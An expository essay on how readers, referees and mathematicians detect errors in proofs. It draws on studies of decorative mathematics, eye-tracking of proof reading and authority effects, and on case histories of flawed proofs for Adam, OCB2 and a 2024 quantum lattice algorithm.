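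Later evidence on prose is mixed. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) found that members of the public thought scientists were less intelligent, but more credible and trustworthy, when summaries of their work were simpler. A second experiment with four times as many summaries also found the difference in perceived intelligence, but the other two differences were weaker and less certain. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Up to 2023, papers that were easier to read were more likely to be accepted. In 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become available, papers that were harder to read were more likely to be accepted, although so were papers with short sentences. All of these associations were weak.

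Some evidence also suggests that equations put readers off. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson, in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012), studied how often other researchers cited papers in ecology and evolution. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Theoretical papers, however, tended to cite long, equation-dense work more. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

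Andrew Fernandes replied that the study offered no evidence that equations caused the drop in citations. Papers full of equations may cover narrower topics or have fewer potential readers for other reasons. Chitnis and Smith blamed biologists' lack of mathematical training. In 2015, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas argued that the pattern was an artefact of how Fawcett and Higginson had plotted their data, and that physics papers did not show it. Higginson and Fawcett answered that their conclusion had come from a statistical analysis, not a plot, and that when they analysed the physics data in the same way, equation-dense papers were cited less there too. That strengthens the case for an association but does not answer Fernandes's objection about causation.

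These findings are compatible with Eriksson's, because rating a paper and using it are different tasks. His participants could rate an abstract without understanding its last sentence. A biologist who wants to build on a paper has to understand it, and every equation makes that more work. The same person may therefore admire a mathematical paper but never read it properly. One equation at the end of an abstract is also easier to skip than several on every page.

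A referee has to both judge the paper and check it. The worst case for detection would be a referee who takes the equations as a sign of competence but skips them because they are hard to follow. That referee would give a higher score to passages that nobody had checked. None of these experiments tested this combination directly, but it is a natural risk when a paper uses mathematics that its usual readers do not know well.

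A possible example comes from psychology. Three papers published between 1999 and 2005 used differential equations to model human interaction and emotion, and the last derived a critical ratio of positive to negative emotions above which people were supposed to flourish. Eight years after that paper, in *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013), critics argued that nothing in the three papers justified applying the equations to emotions. They compared the work to a satirical recipe from 1972 for copying formulas from a mathematics textbook without worrying whether they had anything to do with human behaviour. Nobody knows what the referees thought of the equations, but Eriksson's results suggest that readers trained outside mathematics would have been ill-equipped to challenge them.

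### Decorative mathematics in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers generally have mathematical training, so on Eriksson's evidence they should be harder to impress, but some of them have doubted this. In their 2018 opinion paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt complained about "mathiness", a term they took from the economist Paul Romer. They meant mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying, often because the author never explains how the formal statements relate to the informal ones. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and the appearance of technical depth can make weak arguments in the prose look stronger.

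Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced postdoctoral researcher told him that a paper needed more equations. The researcher did not approve of this but thought it was how reviewing worked. Steinhardt gave an example of a spurious theorem from one of his own papers. The paper discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the algorithm it proposed but may have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

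Their most telling example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, but the paper was mainly about neural networks, and training them is generally not a convex problem. The proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam worked well in practice, so readers had little reason to check a theorem that the main result did not depend on. Errors in such proofs can therefore be easy to miss, though they may also do less harm.

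Lipton and Steinhardt chose examples from their own work and that of established researchers they admired, to avoid embarrassing students. Their cases show that the practice existed in 2018, but not how common it was or whether it got papers accepted.

The associations in larger, more recent datasets are mostly small. Jung and colleagues compared the number of equations in 8,586 ICLR submissions with reviewers' scores for contribution. The rank correlation was 0.054, so equation counts accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ranks. The correlation for tables was higher, at 0.093. In an earlier set of 6,387 submissions, equation counts had no detectable relationship with scores for technical or empirical novelty. But the researchers stopped counting at ten equations per paper, so they could not distinguish a moderately mathematical paper from a very mathematical one.

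In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) tried to predict acceptance from simple features of about 25,000 ICLR submissions and about 84,000 machine-learning preprints. After adjusting for the other features, an increase of one standard deviation in the density of mathematical notation was associated with about 6% higher odds of acceptance at ICLR and 21% higher odds among the preprints. The same increase in the use of words such as "theorem", "lemma" and "proof" was associated with about 3% and 6% higher odds, and the same increase in paper length with about 60% higher odds in both sets.

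Of the two figures for notation, the 21% is less trustworthy. Konan and colleagues had no record of which preprints were rejected, so they counted a paper as rejected if its authors had formatted it for a conference but it never appeared in the proceedings. Many of the accepted preprints were versions uploaded after review, and their authors may have added mathematics because a reviewer asked for it.

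The overall look of a paper may matter more than its equations. Konan and colleagues trained an AI model on images of papers' pages, and it predicted ICLR decisions with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell only to 66% when they shrank ten pages into a single image, from which a model could recover only about 30% of the text. This does not show that polish swayed the reviewers, since people who do better research may also prepare better figures, and the remaining text could have helped the model. Some AI graders of proofs show a similarly weak pattern. In *QEDBench* (2026), two graders gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser notation, while a third did not.

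None of these counts distinguish equations the argument needs from decorative ones. If theorems often improve papers, some of the small advantage is deserved, and even less of it can be due to decoration. But the correlation could also be near zero because the mathematics impresses some reviewers and puts off others, and the two effects cancel out. Separating these effects would take an experiment like Eriksson's on real submissions, with qualified referees who read the same paper with and without the irrelevant mathematics.

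## Mathematicians judging short proofs

Eriksson suspected that readers need mathematical skill to recognise meaningless mathematics. Research mathematicians have that skill, and an argument that fits on a page has few steps where an error could go unnoticed. If experts can reliably detect unsound arguments anywhere, they should be able to when mathematicians judge short proofs.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 research-active mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University as they read six short arguments. Participants took as long as they liked over each argument and then said whether it was valid. The researchers presented four of the arguments as students' work, all of them attempted proofs that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. They presented the other two,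 one about prime numbers and one about the integral of 1/x, as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

### Clear errors and debatable arguments

Three of the six arguments contained clear errors. One had an algebra mistake, followed by the conclusion that a number was divisible by 3 just after a step showing that it left a remainder of 1. Another started from the assumption that n is a multiple of 3, which was the statement to be proved.

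The error is subtler in the argument that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Suppose there are only finitely many. Their product plus 4 also leaves a remainder of 1, and none of these primes divides it, because each divides the product but not 4. The contradiction then relies on the claim that every number with a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime with a remainder of 1. This is false, since 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor is 3. The claim looks plausible partly because the corresponding one for a remainder of 3 is true. The theorem is also true, so a reader could not find the error by doubting the conclusion.

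| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, faulty algebra | 12 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, assumes its conclusion | 12 | 7 |
| Primes, false statement | 12 | 10 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 5 | 7 |
| Divisibility by 3, short direct argument | 7 | 14 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 | 7 |

Every mathematician rejected all three of the clearly flawed arguments. The students rejected them 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The mathematicians rejected the other three arguments, whose validity was debatable, 50% of the time and the students 52%, with no detectable difference between the groups. This suggests that the mathematicians didn't catch more of the clear errors just because they were more willing to object, since that would have led them to reject more of the debatable arguments too.

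However, the sample was small. If each mathematician had a 5% chance of missing each clear error, independently of the others, the group would have a 16% chance of catching all of them. Inglis and Alcock also counted verdicts rather than reasons, so some mathematicians may have rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

A false-alarm rate for proofs is hard to calculate when an argument's validity is debatable. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument by contradiction, although its algebra is correct, it covers every case, and earlier researchers had labelled it "The Real Thing". One complained that the author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order or explained them. The mathematicians' false-alarm rate on this argument was 42% if it counts as sound, but those five may not have raised a false alarm if a proof has to be clearly explained to be valid.

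The short direct argument goes from "n times n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without giving a reason. The step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But a reader could object that this fact is almost exactly what the author has to prove.

### How the mathematicians read

The eye movements suggest that the mathematicians caught the errors by spending longer on the words around the formulas. These words usually explain how one line is supposed to follow from another. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulas, but this was 45% of the mathematicians' reading time and 55% of the students'. Inglis and Alcock cite a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected teachers to give algebraic arguments the best marks even when the algebra was nonsense.

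The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often each reader looked back from a line to the one before it and then returned. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return trips at lines that draw a conclusion needing a reason than at lines that only introduce a definition, while the students made 5.0 more. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046), but it fits the idea that mathematicians look for the unstated reason behind each step. Eye movements cannot show whether a reader found that reason or judged it correctly.

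Mathematicians do not always describe their own reading accurately. In earlier interviews, several had said that they first read a proof quickly for an overview and then returned to the details, but the eye-tracking data did not show this. On average, the mathematicians had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One told the researchers afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match her description. These proofs may have been too short to need an overview, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, also found no evidence of skimming when experts read entire research papers.

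Telling people to check a proof may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to read some proofs to judge their validity and others to understand them. The readers' eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks.

### A calculus argument that divided mathematicians

The argument about the integral of 1/x split the mathematicians six to six. The usual rule for integrating a power of x is

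∫ x^k dx = x^(k+1)/(k+1) + c

This rule fails when k is −1, because it would require dividing by zero. The argument tries to deal with that case by letting k approach −1:

1. Subtracting 1/(k+1) from the fraction only changes the constant, so the integral also equals (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1) + c′.
2. Call the new fraction y and write m for k+1. Then y = (x^m − 1)/m, and solving for x gives x = (1 + ym)^(1/m).
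3. Write n for 1/m, so that x = (1 + y/n)^n. As k approaches −1, n grows without limit and the right-hand side tends to e^y, "by properties of e".
4. Therefore y tends to ln(x), and the integral of x^k tends to ln(x) + c′.
5. Therefore the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c′.

The conclusion is correct for positive x, but the argument leaves out many steps. One mathematician did not know which definitions of e^y and the logarithm the argument relied on. She pointed out that mathematicians usually define the logarithm as the integral of 1/x, which would leave nothing to prove, but she still bet that the argument worked. Another worried about how much calculus the author had hidden behind "properties of e", but thought the argument was probably valid.

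The proof has other gaps. Step 3 uses a limit that holds when y is fixed, but for a given x, y changes with n. Step 5 assumes that the integral of a limit equals the limit of the integrals. This is not true in general, but it is true here because, on any closed interval of positive numbers, the largest difference between x^k and 1/x shrinks to zero as k approaches −1. An author could fill all these gaps with standard results, so the mathematicians had to decide whether an argument with repairable omissions counts as a proof.

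In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked a larger sample of 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a single purported proof, also from undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because one specific objection is enough to reject a proof, while anyone who accepts it may worry about having missed something.

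The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their verdict. This is the best evidence that the disagreement came from different standards, because people who had missed a fatal error should have changed their minds once they saw it. But it is not conclusive, because people often defend judgements they have already made, and some of these mathematicians may not have seen why the objection mattered. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians could also reflect either standards or knowledge, since applied mathematicians may demand less detail or may be less practised at spotting which steps need justification.

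Mathematicians agree much more on ordinary proofs than on unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical arguments, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

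This result is compatible with the 2013 study because that study used a single argument, while Weber and Czocher also included typical proofs. It suggests that mathematicians rarely reject ordinary valid proofs, but it doesn't measure how well they detect errors, since they agreed that the typical proofs were valid. Together with the unanimous rejections at Loughborough, it indicates that mathematicians disagree mostly about arguments that reach a true conclusion but omit something or use an unusual method.

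In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed mathematicians and students a visual argument with or without a passage describing the image. Both groups found the argument significantly more persuasive with the description. The researchers suggest that the text made readers worry less about using a picture as evidence. If so, accompanying text can make even experts less critical of an argument.

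### The author's name

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments on whether readers find an argument more persuasive when they know an expert wrote it. The first involved 190 research-active mathematicians and 194 undergraduates. Some participants were told that an expert mathematician had written an argument, while others read it without an author's name. In some situations, both mathematicians and students found the argument more persuasive when they knew it came from an expert. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when the reader already has some doubt about the argument.

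On this account, a famous name would not persuade a reader who has found a definite error in the argument. It would matter most when the reader cannot tell whether a step is correct, which is also when the reader most needs to check it. Trusting the expert may still be reasonable, because the name is evidence about the argument. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that some mathematicians become highly confident in a result because of such evidence. But a referee who relies on the author's reputation is no longer an independent check on the author.

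In an interview study, mathematicians judged identical text differently depending on its supposed author. Davies, Miller and Infante analysed interviews with nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (2021). The interviewers showed them three proofs with some details missing, such as definitions of new variables, and said that a colleague had presented these in a lecture. One proof showed that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. The interviewers then said that a student had written the same text.

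Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they came from a colleague but were more critical when they came from a student. One said that when a colleague presents a proof, "my default assumption is that [it] should be correct". Several thought gaps in a lecture could be useful because they made students think. They wanted students to write down the details to show they understood them.

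This change mostly concerned standards, because the omissions were small and all nine mathematicians could follow the arguments without the missing details. The change is also partly reasonable, since a proof in an exam, unlike a proof in a lecture, tests whether its author understands it. Everyone also heard about the colleague before the student, so some may have become more critical because they were reading the text a second time. The default assumption of correctness is more worrying for error detection, because someone who starts with it may not look for errors.

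### What referees say they check

Referees of mathematics journals usually know who wrote the paper. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes a mathematician on refereeing a 50-page paper by someone famous. He was short of time, and when he couldn't tell whether a doubtful step was wrong or just beyond him, he tended to believe it, reasoning that "he's publishing it, not I, so it's his responsibility".

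Geist and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Six editors thought referees should check all proofs in detail, and five thought they should check some of them. One of the six added that he was happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. This figure reflects the opinions of very few editors and is not a measured detection rate.

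*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) is based on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports on correctness. Journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper because the work takes so long. The interviewees said they typically spent eight to ten hours checking a paper, although one had once done nothing else for about six weeks.

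Eight to ten hours is several times longer than reviewers spent on each paper in the *BMJ* training trial, but it isn't much for a research proof. A referee who spends nine hours on a 20-page paper with 40 lines to a page has about 40 seconds per line. The mathematicians at Loughborough spent very roughly half that long on each line of undergraduate mathematics. Referees also have to use those hours to write the report and judge whether the result is interesting.

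Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that they did not check a paper line by line. They closely read the steps the proof depended on, and often knew from their own attempts at the problem where the difficulty had to be. They also closely read anything suspicious, such as a result that seemed too strong for the methods used. They spent much less time on parts that looked plausible. One interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part". These accounts may be inaccurate in detail, since mathematicians in the eye-tracking study described their own reading poorly, but referees have little reason to exaggerate how much they skip.

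The author's reputation also influences how carefully referees read. Interviewees said they trusted established mathematicians in their own specialities, but checked more carefully when an author was young, had a record of mistakes or was writing in an unfamiliar area. At the *BMJ*, hiding authors' names made no detectable difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. That result may not apply to mathematics, where referees use the name to decide which steps to check. The American Mathematical Society announced in 2022 that two of its journals would hide authors' names from referees, which could eventually provide better evidence.

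Referees in mathematical fields seem to agree with one another more than referees elsewhere. Geist and colleagues compared referees' recommendations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, but averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences. The 0.78 comes from a single conference, and the recommendations also reflected how interesting the papers were. Referees who trusted the same well-known author would also have agreed without checking the proof.

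### When a gap hides an error

Mathematicians seem to disagree about short proofs mainly over how much an author may leave out. These standards also affect which errors referees miss, because a referee who considers a step routine has no reason to check it.

Two of the Loughborough arguments illustrate this. Each contains an unproved statement, which is true in the short direct argument and false in the argument about primes. A referee who accepted unproved statements whenever they looked plausible might have passed both. The mathematicians all rejected the argument about primes, but they had only nine lines to read, and their only task was to decide whether the argument was valid. A long paper, whether by a person or an AI system, can contain hundreds of unproved steps.

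Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often, they find a step they cannot follow and ask the author to explain it. Some of these requests turn out to be unnecessary. One referee wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" In other cases, the author cannot fill the gap and withdraws the paper. Occasionally, the referee remains unconvinced but cannot identify an error. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they believed was wrong without finding a mistake.

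Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, exposed a fundamental flaw in it by asking Wiles about a step he did not understand. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Katz regularly emailed Wiles such questions, and Wiles could easily answer most of them. Katz had already heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course without noticing the flaw.

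## Published proofs that stood for years before an error was found

Katz exposed the flaw in Wiles's proof before publication. Other errors get past referees and remain in the literature until someone else finds them. One lasted more than three years in the paper that introduced the training algorithm Adam, and another lasted 14 years in the security proof of an international encryption standard. A third, in a 2024 paper on quantum algorithms, lasted eight days. In all three cases, a competent argument relied on a condition that did not hold.

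### The sign that the Adam proof needed

Lipton and Steinhardt used Adam's convergence theorem as an example of mathematics that a paper did not need. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) stated the theorem in terms of regret, which is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They claimed that for convex losses with bounded slopes, Adam's average regret over T steps shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√T, and they put the proof in an appendix.

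Consider a single parameter x, and leave out momentum, a feature of Adam that averages recent slopes. At step t, Adam computes the slope g_t of the current loss and updates a running average v_t of the squared slopes. It then moves x downhill, dividing the slope by the square root of that average:

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

x_(t+1) = x_t − α_t·g_t/√v_t

The step size α_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The setting β₂, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old slopes fade from the average.

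To prove the theorem, Kingma and Ba had to bound a sum of squared distances between x_t and the best point. Each distance has a weight proportional to

Γ_t = √v_t/α_t − √v_(t−1)/α_(t−1)

Replacing every squared distance with the largest possible one makes almost everything in the sum cancel. But this gives a valid upper bound only if the weight Γ_t is never negative, because increasing a distance that has a negative weight lowers the total. Ordinary gradient descent has no v_t and its step size only shrinks, so the weights are always positive. In Adam, √v_t can fall sharply after a large slope, which makes Γ_t negative. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), which first appeared in 2018, identified the assumption that Γ_t is never negative as the main error in the proof.

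They also showed that the theorem is false. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C greater than 2. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which the theorem allows. If C is 3, β₂ is 0.1, and the running average soon settles into this cycle:

| Loss | Slope | √v_t | Movement of x, in step sizes |
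|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

Gradient descent would move x three units left and two units right in each cycle, so x would approach −1. Adam divides the large slope by a much larger number than it uses for the small slopes, so x moves right by about 0.68 step sizes per cycle until it reaches +1, the worst available point. After that, Adam's regret grows by at least 2C − 4 in every cycle, and its average never reaches zero. Γ_t is negative when √v_t falls from 2.86 to 1.31.

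Kingma and Ba recommended a β₂ of 0.999, far from the 0.1 in this example. But Reddi and colleagues constructed similar examples for a wide range of constant settings, including the usual ones. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the result to all constant settings, with slopes no larger than 3.

Kingma and Ba found that Adam did about as well as a leading alternative even on logistic regression, a convex problem. Heilman and Mohanty report that the Adam paper has nearly 250,000 citations, and that developers trained GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with settings to which the 2018 counterexamples apply. Adam can work well with those settings because the counterexamples are tailored to them. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that Reddi and colleagues needed a different sequence of losses for each setting. If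 the losses are fixed first, one can choose settings for which Adam converges.

Adam's failures in practice did give a clue, however. Reddi and colleagues cited reports that Adam and similar algorithms sometimes failed to converge, for example in models with very many possible outputs. In such cases, a few rare slopes carry much of the information, but their influence fades quickly. The three-step example reproduces this problem and is simple enough to check by hand.

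### An error in the repaired proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified algorithm, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far. This maximum never decreases, so Γ_t cannot become negative. They also found problems in two lemmas of the original proof, but their own proof followed it closely and repeated another of its errors.

With momentum included, each term of the sum has a factor 1/(1 − β₁,t), where β₁,t may change from step to step but never exceeds β₁. Reddi and colleagues replaced this factor with the constant 1/(1 − β₁), which is at least as large. This replacement is safe only if the quantity being multiplied is not negative, but that quantity is the reduction in squared distance to the best point, which is negative whenever the algorithm moves away from that point.

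Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, demonstrated an error in Reddi and colleagues' proof that AMSGrad converges. Using losses from one of Reddi and colleagues' own simulations, they showed that a quantity in the proof was positive at the first step and negative at the second. They found the same error in four other papers, including Kingma and Ba's. They posted their work on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof on 19 April. The correction changed the bound by only a constant factor, so AMSGrad still converges.

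Researchers who had just refuted a famous theorem over an unjustified sign missed another unjustified sign in the same sum. Heilman and Mohanty also report gaps in a later proof that Adam can diverge, including functions that are discontinuous for most choices of a constant and a condition that seems to exclude some settings the theorem covers. They think the gaps can be filled.

### A rule that OCB2 broke

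OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect tampering. The sender attaches a tag, a short code that the recipient recomputes and compares. OCB2 uses a block cipher, which encrypts a fixed number of bits at a time, typically 128. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a proof that it is secure if the block cipher is. In 2009, OCB2 became part of the international standard ISO/IEC 19772.

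Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another that the recipient will always accept. The attack takes almost no computation and works with any block cipher. They confirmed the attack on the OCB2 reference code.

Rogaway had built OCB2 from XEX*, a component that encrypts a block in one of two ways. E denotes the block cipher, and ⊕ combines two bit strings so that equal strings cancel. The mask is a secret string that depends on the block's position and on the nonce, a number the sender uses for only one message.

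- XEX(block) = E(block ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask
- XE(block) = E(block ⊕ mask)

Rogaway proved that XEX* is secure as long as an attacker never has XE run in reverse and never gets both XEX and XE applied with the same nonce and position. Without the second condition, an attacker could have the same block put through both and combine the results, which would cancel everything except the mask, which is supposed to be secret.

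Rogaway could apply this result to OCB2 only if no attacker could break either rule. OCB2 uses XE for the last block of a message and XEX for the earlier ones, so no position gets both within a single message. But an attacker can get both in the same position by using messages of different lengths. When the sender encrypts a two-block message, OCB2 uses XEX for the first block. If the attacker then sends the recipient a one-block message with the same nonce, that block is the last one, so the recipient uses XE in position 1. This breaks the second rule, so the proof does not apply to OCB2.

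The forgery uses this overlap. Let mask₁ and mask₂ be the masks for positions 1 and 2, and let len be the fixed string encoding the length of a full block.

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is len and whose second block is known. The first encrypted block is E(len ⊕ mask₁) ⊕ mask₁.
2. OCB2 encrypts the second block by combining it with E(len ⊕ mask₂). The attacker knows the block before and after encryption, so combining the two reveals E(len ⊕ mask₂).
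3. The attacker combines the first encrypted block with len and sends the result as a one-block message, with the same nonce and with E(len ⊕ mask₂) as its tag.
4. The recipient treats this block as the last one and combines it with E(len ⊕ mask₁). What remains is len ⊕ mask₁.
5. To check the tag, the recipient combines this with a third mask, which happens to equal mask₁ ⊕ mask₂, and encrypts the result. The two copies of mask₁ cancel, which leaves E(len ⊕ mask₂), exactly the tag that the attacker sent.

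In their talk slides, *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, Minematsu and Inoue (2018) traced the error to a brief passage in Rogaway's paper. According to that passage, the last two uses of the component needed only a weaker kind of security than the others. This is reasonable if every message has the same length, but to see the problem, a referee would have had to think of comparing messages of different lengths.

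Cryptographers had already studied attacks on the OCB family. Inoue and Minematsu list some that needed about as much data as the security proofs allowed, roughly 2⁶⁴ blocks for a 128-bit cipher, and others on systems that broke the rules for use, for example by repeating a nonce. These attacks were at or outside the limits of the proofs. The proofs had convinced people that OCB2 was secure within those limits, which may have discouraged them from looking for a simple attack.

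The two researchers who found the flaw were rereading the OCB2 proof for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements when they noticed a small gap. They believed the design was sound, so they first tried to repair the gap.

Even then, they at first underestimated the flaw, writing that their attacks did not break the secrecy of messages. Within about two weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata showed that an attacker who can submit forged messages for decryption can also read encrypted ones. In January 2019, the responsible standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that OCB2 should no longer be used, and ISO/IEC (2020) dropped it from the next edition of the standard. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying" but noted that Rogaway had recommended its successor, OCB3, for years.

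As with OCB2, the proof of one component of OCB3 needed a condition that the finished design did not meet, and the error stood for 12 years. OCB3's designers published it in 2011, and a competition for authenticated encryption schemes selected it for its final portfolio in 2019. Liénardy and Lafitte (2023), in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, found that the proof of one lemma excludes a certain input to the block cipher, but the specification allows it. Nonces shorter than six bits can produce this input. With an empty nonce, an attacker's first forgery attempt succeeds one time in eight, whereas the theorem puts the limit at about one in 10³⁶. The practical danger is smaller than with OCB2 because most guidance recommends longer nonces and several software libraries reject empty ones.

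### Eight days in April 2024

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced an efficient quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of this problem to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Learning with errors is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the distance from a grid point to its nearest neighbour.

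Chen claimed to estimate the shortest distance in an n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. The best factor that earlier efficient algorithms could guarantee grew exponentially with n. In *That IACR preprint*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024) wrote that the result would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, though it did not quite break the main lattice-based systems.

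Experts began discussing the paper the day it appeared, when a forum user named D P (2024) asked a mailing list on post-quantum cryptography whether the algorithm was valid. The thread has had 7,021 views. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about an error in step 9, on page 37. The step wrongly treated the amplitudes of a quantum state as if they repeated at regular intervals. Chen added a note to the paper the same day, saying that he did not know how to fix the error and that the main claim no longer held.

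Bruce Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, pointed out that people cannot yet code and test quantum algorithms like this one, and advised suspicion of claims about their speed until they can. Wu and Vidick therefore had to find the error by analysing the argument. That they found it independently suggests that a specialist who read closely could find it, but nobody knows how many other specialists read page 37 and missed it.

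### Readers, stakes and attempts to break the result

| | Adam | OCB2 | Chen's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until someone reported the error | Over 3 years | 14 years | 8 days |
| False assumption | Γ_t is never negative | No attacker can break the rules of XEX* | A quantum state repeats regularly |
| What depended on the proof | Little in practice | Trust in an encryption standard | A threat to lattice-based encryption |
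| Could people test the result? | Yes, by simulation | Yes, by attacking the code | No |

A few people who read a proof closely are more likely to find an error than thousands who only cite it, so the number of readers does not explain these differences by itself. Adam's paper had a very large readership, but most people who cite it want the algorithm, which they can use without reading the appendix. Chen's readers had no working program to try and no other evidence for the claim, so they could evaluate it only by checking the argument.

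High stakes do not guarantee quick detection either. Much depended on the OCB2 proof, yet its error went unnoticed for longer than the errors in the other two. A possible explanation is that its conclusion was reassuring, while Chen's was alarming. Many cryptographers had reason to hope that Chen was wrong, which may have made them read more critically, as some reviewers of unwelcome results seem to do.

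The length of a proof made surprisingly little difference to how quickly people found the error. The error they found fastest was on page 37 of a highly technical paper. The hard part was thinking of the right example, even when the example was simple. The Adam theorem fails on a repeating sequence of three linear functions, and the OCB2 forgery needs a message of only two blocks.

People can also use a result for years without testing whether it is sound. OCB2 works correctly between honest users, so ordinary use would not have revealed the flaw. Someone had to construct a message that no honest sender would produce. Adam's users could notice that training sometimes failed, but they could blame their settings or data, and the many successes made the theorem look right. In both cases, a deliberately constructed example exposed the error after years of successful use.

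The three cases differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most. Chen's paper was also a preprint that specialists examined in public, whereas Adam and OCB2 had already appeared at conferences. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a single referee would have done with any of them.

The errors themselves are more alike, because to find each one a reader had to check whether a condition needed at one point in the argument held there. None was an arithmetic slip that a reader could catch by comparing two lines. A proof assistant would have forced the author to show that the condition held.

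### Errors that nobody has found

This comparison leaves out errors that nobody has found, so the delays before discovery probably make error detection look better than it is. If each faulty proof had a 5% chance of being exposed every year, 49% of the errors would still be hidden after 14 years.

The known cases are also unrepresentative because people examine famous results more closely. Hundreds of thousands of citations gave researchers a reason to investigate Adam, and an ISO standard is an attractive target. An error in a paper that few people read may never be found, though it may also do less harm.

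A third bias is that known errors probably include too few faulty proofs of true theorems, compared with false theorems. A counterexample, a failed experiment or a successful attack can eventually expose a false theorem, but when the theorem is true, someone has to find the error by examining the proof. The error in the AMSGrad proof was almost of this kind, since correcting it changed only a constant. Tran and Le found it in five papers, and apparently no one had noticed it before in four of them.

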